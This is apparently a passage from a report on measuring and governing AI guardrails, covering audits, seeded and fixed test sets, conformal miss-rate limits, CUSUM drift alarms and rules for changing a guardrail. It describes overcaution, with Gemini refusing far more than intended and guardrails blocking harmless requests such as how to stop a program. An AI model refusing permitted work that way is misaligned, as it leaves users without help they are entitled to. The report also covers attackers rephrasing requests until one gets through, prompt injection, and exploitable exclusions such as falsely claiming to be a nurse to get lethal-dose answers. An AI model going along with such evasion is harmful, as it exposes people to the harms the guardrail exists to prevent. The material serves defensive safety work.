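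Privacy is a harder problem for chatbots than for Pinterest, because people tell chatbots things they would never post. Pinterest shows its labellers the content but not who viewed it, and uses their labels only for measurement, never to act against a user. A chatbot company would struggle to keep to measurement alone if an auditor read a credible threat of violence. It can limit the intrusion by removing names and having a model read most of the sample. But it can't audit conversations it has agreed not to keep, so the guardrail's miss rate could be higher for customers with a retention exemption without anyone knowing.

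### Fixed test sets

A company can also keep a set of known harmful requests and require each new version of a guardrail to catch at least as many as the last one did. This takes little effort, and because the requests stay the same, a change in the score reflects a change in the guardrail. The company should also hold the false alarm rate steady when it compares versions. For security alerts, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting how many alerts a filter removes at a fixed miss rate, so that a team can't present a higher threshold as an improvement.

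Miss rates measured on small test sets are very uncertain. A guardrail that catches all 300 requests in a test could still miss 1% of similar ones. The 17% miss rate Anthropic published for auto mode came from 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

Fixed tests also become outdated as attackers change their methods, and they can leak into training data. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one widely used detector got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data but scored zero on 200 examples it had not seen. The detector may also have scored zero because it was built to spot prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) and the new examples may have been a different kind of attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models and found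 that performance fell by as much as 57.2% on new prompts, which also suggests leakage.

Keeping the test private and regularly replacing part of it helps with both problems. To keep results comparable, the company should run both the old and new guardrails on the replacement requests, and should not choose only requests that the old guardrail got wrong.

### Seeded tests

Airports mix test cases into live work. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. Airports do this partly because people miss targets more often when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

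In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the fake threats projected into X-ray images of bags. When 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, they considered 34% unrealistic. For instance, a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Such threats should be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch.

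Seeded tests can also lapse with few people noticing. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2016 that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had turned projection off on some new machines for long periods because of software problems. In one year, nearly 14% of airports sent in no results. The TSA also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. When an outside contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in tests run by local staff. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. The gap narrowed after the TSA shared the contractor's findings with airports. The TSA issued new rules on projection data in October 2016.

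An AI company could test its guardrail by sending requests it knows are harmful through ordinary accounts. This would check the whole system, including whether a filter is switched on and whether a flag reaches a reviewer. The results would only cover dangers the testers had thought of, and the company would have to keep the test accounts secret from the people who run the guardrail.

A classifier doesn't lose concentration, so seeding can measure its performance but won't improve it. Seeding might improve human reviewers' performance, but the evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also caused more false alarms. In breast screening, inserting test cases did no better than screening each scan twice.

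### Setting a limit on misses

Once a company has a good set of harmful examples, it can use them to choose the threshold. Neyman–Pearson classification sets a limit on the rate of the more serious error, then makes the rate of the other error as low as possible. For a guardrail, this means choosing the highest threshold that keeps the miss rate under the limit, without assigning a numerical weight to each type of error.

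Suppose the limit is 5% and the company has 1,000 harmful requests. It could raise the threshold until the guardrail misses 50 of them. But the sample might happen to be easy, and there is roughly an even chance that the true miss rate is above 5%. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe two ways to allow for this:

- Conformal risk control adds one imaginary miss, so that (misses + 1) / (1,000 + 1) must be at most 5%. This allows 49 misses. Over many possible samples, the true miss rate will average no more than 5%, though it could be higher for any particular one.
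- A stricter method requires 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%. This allows only 38 misses, so the threshold is lower and there are more false alarms.

Both guarantees assume that future harmful requests are exchangeable with the examples, as if all of them had been shuffled together and then split at random. They still hold if twice as many people send the same mix of harmful requests, but can fail if people start sending a different kind.

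*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) applied this approach to guardrails that have no adjustable threshold. In these guardrails, a general-purpose model follows written instructions and answers "block" or "allow". The researchers searched for instructions that allowed as many harmless requests as possible while keeping misses under a limit. In one test of prompt injection, raising the limit from 10% to 30% increased the share of harmless requests allowed from 78% to 89%. Misses on new data stayed within the limit for every approved set of instructions. The simpler of their two methods found no instructions it could approve in 4 of 12 settings. Limits of 10% to 30% are far too loose for the most dangerous requests, and tighter limits would need many more examples.

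The same mathematics can limit false alarms instead. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used it to limit how often a Claude model flagged legitimate emails as phishing. False alarms fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but misses rose from 6.2% to 12.5%. A company that advertises a "statistical guarantee" should therefore say which error the guarantee covers.

Guaranteeing a limit on false alarms doesn't make a monitor better at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones either. Schirmer and colleagues tested a monitor with such a limit on two collections of harmful conversations, and the limit held in both. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful cases in one collection, where it used a classifier trained for the task, but fewer than 80% in the other, where it used a general-purpose classifier.

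### When the guarantee fails

Attackers look for requests the guardrail gets wrong, so their requests are not a random sample. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), which studies a different problem, using computer models to choose promising designs, reports that a conformal guarantee held for randomly chosen designs but failed in up to 99% of cases for the design the model ranked highest. An attacker who tries many phrasings and keeps the one that works is selecting in a similar way.

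Jawad and colleagues simulated such an attacker, who could try up to 100 versions of each request. With instructions from an ordinary optimiser, at least one version got through for 80% of requests after 40 attempts. With instructions chosen under the 10% limit, at least one version got through for no more than 7% of requests after 100 attempts. This is encouraging, but the researchers stress that the guarantee doesn't cover repeated attempts, and a more inventive attacker might do better.

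When traffic changes, the company needs new labels to restore the guarantee. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) simulated 100 such changes and tried to repair a safety classifier after each one. A repair that worked on the first attempt took 600 labels. In 13 cases, the repaired classifier never passed the check, however many labels the researchers used, so some changes require a better classifier and not just a new threshold.

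### Detecting slow change

Even a company that audits every week can miss a gradual rise in violations if it only compares each week with the last. Pinterest alerts its staff when a weekly change exceeds the smallest one it can reliably detect, typically 5% to 6.5%. If violations grew by 2% a week, they would nearly triple in a year without necessarily triggering that alert. Testing each product change separately doesn't solve this, because running the full audit for hundreds of simultaneous experiments would be impractical, according to *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026).

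A running test called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adds up small excesses. Suppose a weekly audit normally finds 10 misses. The company allows 2 more for ordinary variation and updates a running total that can't fall below zero:

new total = old total + misses found − 12

It investigates if the total goes above 15. In this invented example, the guardrail is slowly weakening:

| Week | Misses found | Running total |
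|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 14 | 3 |
| 5 | 13 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 7 |
| 7 | 14 | 9 |
| 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 9 | 15 | 16 (alarm) |

No single week's count is alarming. An unchanged guardrail would produce 16 or more misses by chance in about one week in twenty, and a test that judged each week separately might not trigger below 20 misses. The running total triggers the alarm in week 9 because the weekly counts are repeatedly a little high.

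The company must keep the normal level fixed, because if it recalculates that level after every release, each small rise becomes part of the new normal and the total never builds up. A lower alarm level would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms, and staff could start ignoring those too.

An alarm shows that reviewers are finding more misses, but not why. The guardrail may have weakened, more people may be sending harmful requests, or reviewers may have become stricter. Running an older version of the guardrail on the same recent requests would help show whether it has weakened, and relabelling old cases would show whether reviewers have become stricter.

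For the rarest harms, an audit may find too few misses for a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to be useful. The company could instead test the guardrail regularly on a fixed set of harmful requests and use CUSUM to track how far their scores are above the threshold. That margin can shrink for months before the guardrail misses any of the requests.

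## Rules for changing a guardrail

Measurements can show that a guardrail is weakening, but a company still needs rules about who may change it and on what evidence. Researchers, regulators and AI companies have proposed several such rules. Most address a failure that has already happened, but for none of them is there a comparison between organisations that follow the rule and similar ones that don't, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

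### Exclusions with an owner and an expiry date

Exclusions in security rules tend to stay because nobody is responsible for removing them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U suggest giving each one an expiry or review date, so that someone would have to decide whether to keep it. The record would also need to name a responsible team and give the reason for the exclusion, so that a reviewer two years later could tell whether it still made sense.

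One check after a rule's launch wouldn't be enough, because 56% of the exclusions arrived after the rule's first year. But repeated reviews take a lot of time. Of the exclusions the researchers followed, 1,381 were still in force. If each took 20 minutes to review (an invented figure), one round would take about 460 hours.

They therefore propose an order for the reviews, based on how much an exclusion covers and how easily an attacker could fit its terms. An exclusion for any program with a certain file name is easy to exploit, because attackers can name their files as they like. One for a program in a protected system folder is harder, because the attacker first needs permission to write there. The researchers sorted 5,336 excluded files and folders this way, and about 5% fell outside the four main groups:

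| | Anyone can fit the terms | Attacker needs special access |
|---|---|---|
| Covers one file | 50.5% | 18.4% |
| Covers a folder or broad pattern | 12.3% | 13.3% |

Reviewers would start with the 12.3% and leave the 18.4% alone. Before maintainers add an exclusion to a rule, the researchers would also tell them whether it is the only rule that detects a particular technique. The researchers haven't tested whether any of this prevents missed attacks.

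An AI company could rank its exclusions in a similar way. If a classifier allows questions about lethal doses from anyone who claims to be a nurse, a poisoner can get answers by claiming to be one. An exclusion for verified hospital accounts is much harder to exploit.

The company must also decide what happens when an exclusion's review deadline passes. If exclusions lapse automatically, users may get many false alarms because somebody missed a deadline. If they stay until someone acts, the deadline is easy to ignore. A reasonable compromise is to have the guardrail record what it would have flagged without the exclusion, but not block it, for a few weeks before the deadline. This would give the reviewer some of the evidence that the exclusion had been hiding.

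### Using complaints to find errors

Complaints are useful for finding mistakes, even though they are a poor guide to where the threshold should be. *Persona Guardrail*, published in October 2026, describes how Uber keeps these two uses apart. Its guardrail uses a language model to compare each message with written lists of what a customer-service agent should and shouldn't do. A ride-booking assistant, for example, shouldn't give medical advice. Suspected errors start an investigation but never change the live lists automatically:

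1. A stronger model judges a sample of real messages without seeing the guardrail's decisions.
2. Reviewers settle the cases where the two disagree, and check some where they agree.
3. A separate program groups the errors and drafts new wording. It can't change the reviewers' labels or approve its own draft.
4. The draft must reach set scores on clear-cut cases, attacks and real traffic, using examples that played no part in writing it.
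5. After a person approves the draft, it runs silently alongside the live version, and then takes effect for a limited share of traffic. Uber can go back to the old version if something goes wrong.

Complaints could be another source of suspected errors in this process. Checking cases where the two models agree can reveal misses that nobody reported. Uber also limits how many examples come from one source, which would keep an organised group of complainers from dominating the sample.

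In the paper's main test, one round of rewording cut the share of messages that the guardrail wrongly approved from 9.9% to 4.7%. The share it wrongly blocked stayed at just under 4%, so the guardrail had become better at distinguishing acceptable messages from unacceptable ones. Nearly all the improvement was on requests outside the agent's job, which are often harmless. The guardrail detected 97.0% of attacks, barely up from 96.8%. The rewording also drew on errors from that same test, so these figures probably overstate the improvement, although the paper reports a separate check on held-out examples.

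Uber says that in live use the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of messages and wrongly allows less than 2%. This shows that a large company can run such a process, but not that the process prevents threshold erosion, because Uber doesn't compare the guardrail with one tuned directly by complaints. The main drawback is that a user with a valid complaint has to wait for the whole cycle to finish.

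### Minimum standards and one-way discretion

If there is a fixed minimum for safety, the company can't release a version that fails it, however much users like that version. OpenAI promised something similar for behaviour problems after the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 rules for severe risks, also says the company will choose a way to measure each safeguard and set a level of effectiveness for it.

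*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI that coordinates hospital care. If staff override the system too often, it tests a new threshold in the background, which goes live only after clinicians review it. Hospitals can adjust thresholds within a declared range, but they can't remove certain rules, such as the requirement to record every decision. The system is a proof of concept that has run only on past patient data, so there is no evidence yet that it protects anyone.

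A guardrail can also get worse while still meeting a minimum standard. If it misses 2% of harmful requests and the limit is 5%, its miss rate can more than double before anyone has to act.

Another option is to let staff use their judgement in one direction only. Anthropic does this in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it published in July 2026 with Fable 5's cybersecurity rules. Reviewers score how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. The total gives a severity level from 0 to 4. Reviewers may raise the level, for instance when there is no quick fix, but may not lower it. That makes it harder for a team under pressure to understate a serious miss. The drawback is that an overrated jailbreak stays overrated unless the company changes the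 scale.

The rule still leaves discretion over the scores themselves. Anthropic measures the first factor against the tools available at the time, and a zero there makes the whole jailbreak a level 0. In its example, a jailbreak that found the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. Comparing against current tools is sensible, but it lets someone who wants a lower rating argue that other tools already do the same thing. Anthropic made that argument about the Amazon researchers' bypass in June.

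For thresholds, the equivalent would be to let staff on duty tighten a guardrail immediately but require approval to loosen it.

### Comparing with the original

Small changes can each pass testing and still weaken a guardrail when added together. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company tests each new version of a guardrail on the same 1,000 harmful requests and rejects any version that misses over 10 more than the previous one. The original misses 50, and each update misses 8 more than the one before.

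| Version | Misses | Compared with the last version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 58 | +8, passes | +8, passes |
| Update 2 | 66 | +8, passes | +16, fails |
| Update 8 | 114 | +8, passes | +64, fails |

Comparing with the original would have stopped the second update. The other rule lets misses more than double without a single failed test.

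The original guardrail can become a poor standard if the company changes its policy on purpose, as Anthropic did when it let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws. The company could then score the new version under both the old and new policies, and record who reset the baseline and why. This takes extra work and requires keeping the old rules and test requests.

### Who should approve a change?

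Users' enthusiasm helped persuade OpenAI to release the flawed GPT-4o update. A person whose pay or promotion depends on user numbers has a reason to make the same choice, so someone else should approve changes that loosen a guardrail. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal safety group judges safeguards but only makes recommendations. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for its growth, make the final decision.

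The approver of a change needs separate evidence about misses, such as a random audit. An approver who relies on the same analysis as the people proposing the change, as NASA's senior reviewers did, is independent only on paper. The approver should also be accountable for false alarms, because someone blamed only for misses has reason to refuse any loosening.

### Change control plans for medical AI

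The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires the maker of a medical device to get a new authorisation for each significant change, which is a poor fit for AI software that its maker keeps improving. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker can get a set of changes approved in advance, according to *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a guide from the law firm Foley.

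The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, but a significant change that the plan doesn't cover still needs one.

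Take a program that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow the maker to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided it still catches 95% of the strokes in a fixed test. If the retrained program catches only 93%, the maker can't release it under the plan. If the maker wants the program to look for tumours as well, it needs a new review. (The program and its figures are invented.)

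A plan for a chatbot's biology classifier could have the same parts:

| Part of the plan | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Intended changes | Retraining on confirmed false alarms; moving the threshold between 0.4 and 0.5 |
| Methods | Running the old and new versions on the same private set of harmful requests; rolling back if misses exceed a limit |
| Likely effects | Expected false alarms and misses, including what happens if the model's trained refusals change too |
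| Changes that need a new review | Allowing a new subject; adding an exclusion for a new group of users |

This would address both unreviewed loosening and reviews slow enough to delay improvements. The limit on misses should apply to the total change since approval, or a series of permitted changes could together exceed it.

The approach would transfer best to classifiers with a narrow task. A stroke detector has one purpose, and doctors usually find out later whether the patient had a stroke. The approach would be harder to apply to a general chatbot, which has many uses and whose maker may never learn what a user did with an answer. Attackers also keep changing their requests to get past a chatbot's guardrails, a problem stroke detectors don't have. A chatbot plan would therefore need a way to tighten the guardrails quickly in an emergency, and the company would have to keep some of the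 tests secret.

The biggest difference is that the FDA can keep a device off the market, which gives makers a strong reason to write a plan and follow it. A chatbot company could change a plan it had written for itself.

### What the EU Code requires

The closest thing to outside review for chatbots is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter has several rules about weakened safeguards:

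- Before release, a company must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It must include a safety margin that allows for people bypassing or disabling the safeguards.
- It must reassess its whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has good reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, for example because safeguards have become "materially less effective".
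- If a deliberate change to a model seriously undermines the case for its safety, the company must complete a full new risk assessment before releasing the change.
- Each update to the framework or the model's safety report must include a log of what changed and why.

The Code also favours independent monitoring. One accepted way to divide responsibility is to assign the monitoring of these risks to an executive who isn't also in charge of research or products. Its signs of a healthy culture include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and enough independence for the staff who assess risks.

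These duties are substantial, but they could miss threshold erosion, because most apply only when a change is "material" and erosion consists of changes that each look immaterial. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly says the full process applies before a release or a "significant update". A company that compared each change only with the last one might never find a change large enough to trigger that process.

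It is also unclear how the Code applies to a separate classifier. The rule about assessing risks before release refers to a deliberate change to "a model", and a company could argue that raising a classifier's threshold leaves the model unchanged. If the change undermined the safety case, the company would have to update its report, but only within "a reasonable amount of time". Companies must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools or users haven't changed, and some might claim that exception after loosening only a classifier. Under the Code, rules are to be interpreted in light of their purpose, which counts against such narrow readings.

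Most everyday guardrails fall outside these rules because the chapter covers only "systemic" risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the EU Code and a Californian law, gives the example of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Loosening a biology classifier could matter on that scale, unlike loosening a filter for insults. Self-harm guardrails may not count as protection against a systemic risk, yet a company that learns its model led to someone's death must report this to the EU's AI Office within 10 days.

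### When companies can relax their own rules

OpenAI's framework calls for a new review when a significant change in how the company offers a model makes the existing safety reports outdated. It lists releasing the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) as an example, but doesn't mention changing a classifier's threshold. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the safety group decides. OpenAI also says it will review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected.

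The framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, and then:

- judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support that claim

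Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism. The public acknowledgement is valuable because thresholds usually erode without any announcement. The other conditions are weaker than they look. Once a dangerous model is available without protection, a second one may add little to the overall risk, which makes the first condition easier to meet. And if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. The clause may not last, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026.

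Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes published risk reports and outside reviews of them.

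*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies, explains the purpose of the original commitments. If a company said it couldn't safely train a more capable model without certain protections, it would have an urgent reason to build them. It would have much less reason to hurry if it could drop the commitment as the deadline approached.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, is more favourable. It argues that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it won't follow. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

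Both companies cite competitors, not user complaints, as a reason to relax these commitments. But the two pressures are connected, because a frustrated user can switch to a competitor with fewer restrictions.

### Can strict rules protect bad guardrails?

Rules that make guardrails hard to loosen also protect badly designed ones. A rule against weakening alerts could have delayed the repair of the hospital alert for suicidal thoughts, which fired on the wrong diagnoses. Users frustrated by a guardrail may also switch to a tool without one, and the stricter product then prevents less harm than its miss rate suggests. It is hard to say how often this happens, but the programmers who turn off approval prompts show that some people will bypass a guardrail if they can.

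There is a good argument against making every change equally hard. Correcting a clear mistake, such as a refusal to explain how to stop a computer program, shouldn't need the same approval as allowing a new kind of virology question. The EU Code encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting useful medical work, and acknowledges that this precision takes more effort.

The risk that users will leave for unguarded tools is a stronger argument for repairing a bad guardrail quickly than for letting complaints set its threshold. A company can make the repair quickly and still test whether the new version misses things it should catch. If users are leaving, the company can estimate how many and include the estimate in the case for a change, where someone can check it.

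Tightening a guardrail needs review as well. Google's Gemini became far more cautious than the company intended, and hasty tightening after a scandal can block thousands of harmless requests. But requiring approval first could leave a dangerous gap open for days. A company could let staff tighten a guardrail at once, but the new restriction would expire after perhaps 30 days. To keep it, staff would have to show how many harmful requests it stops and how many harmless ones it blocks.
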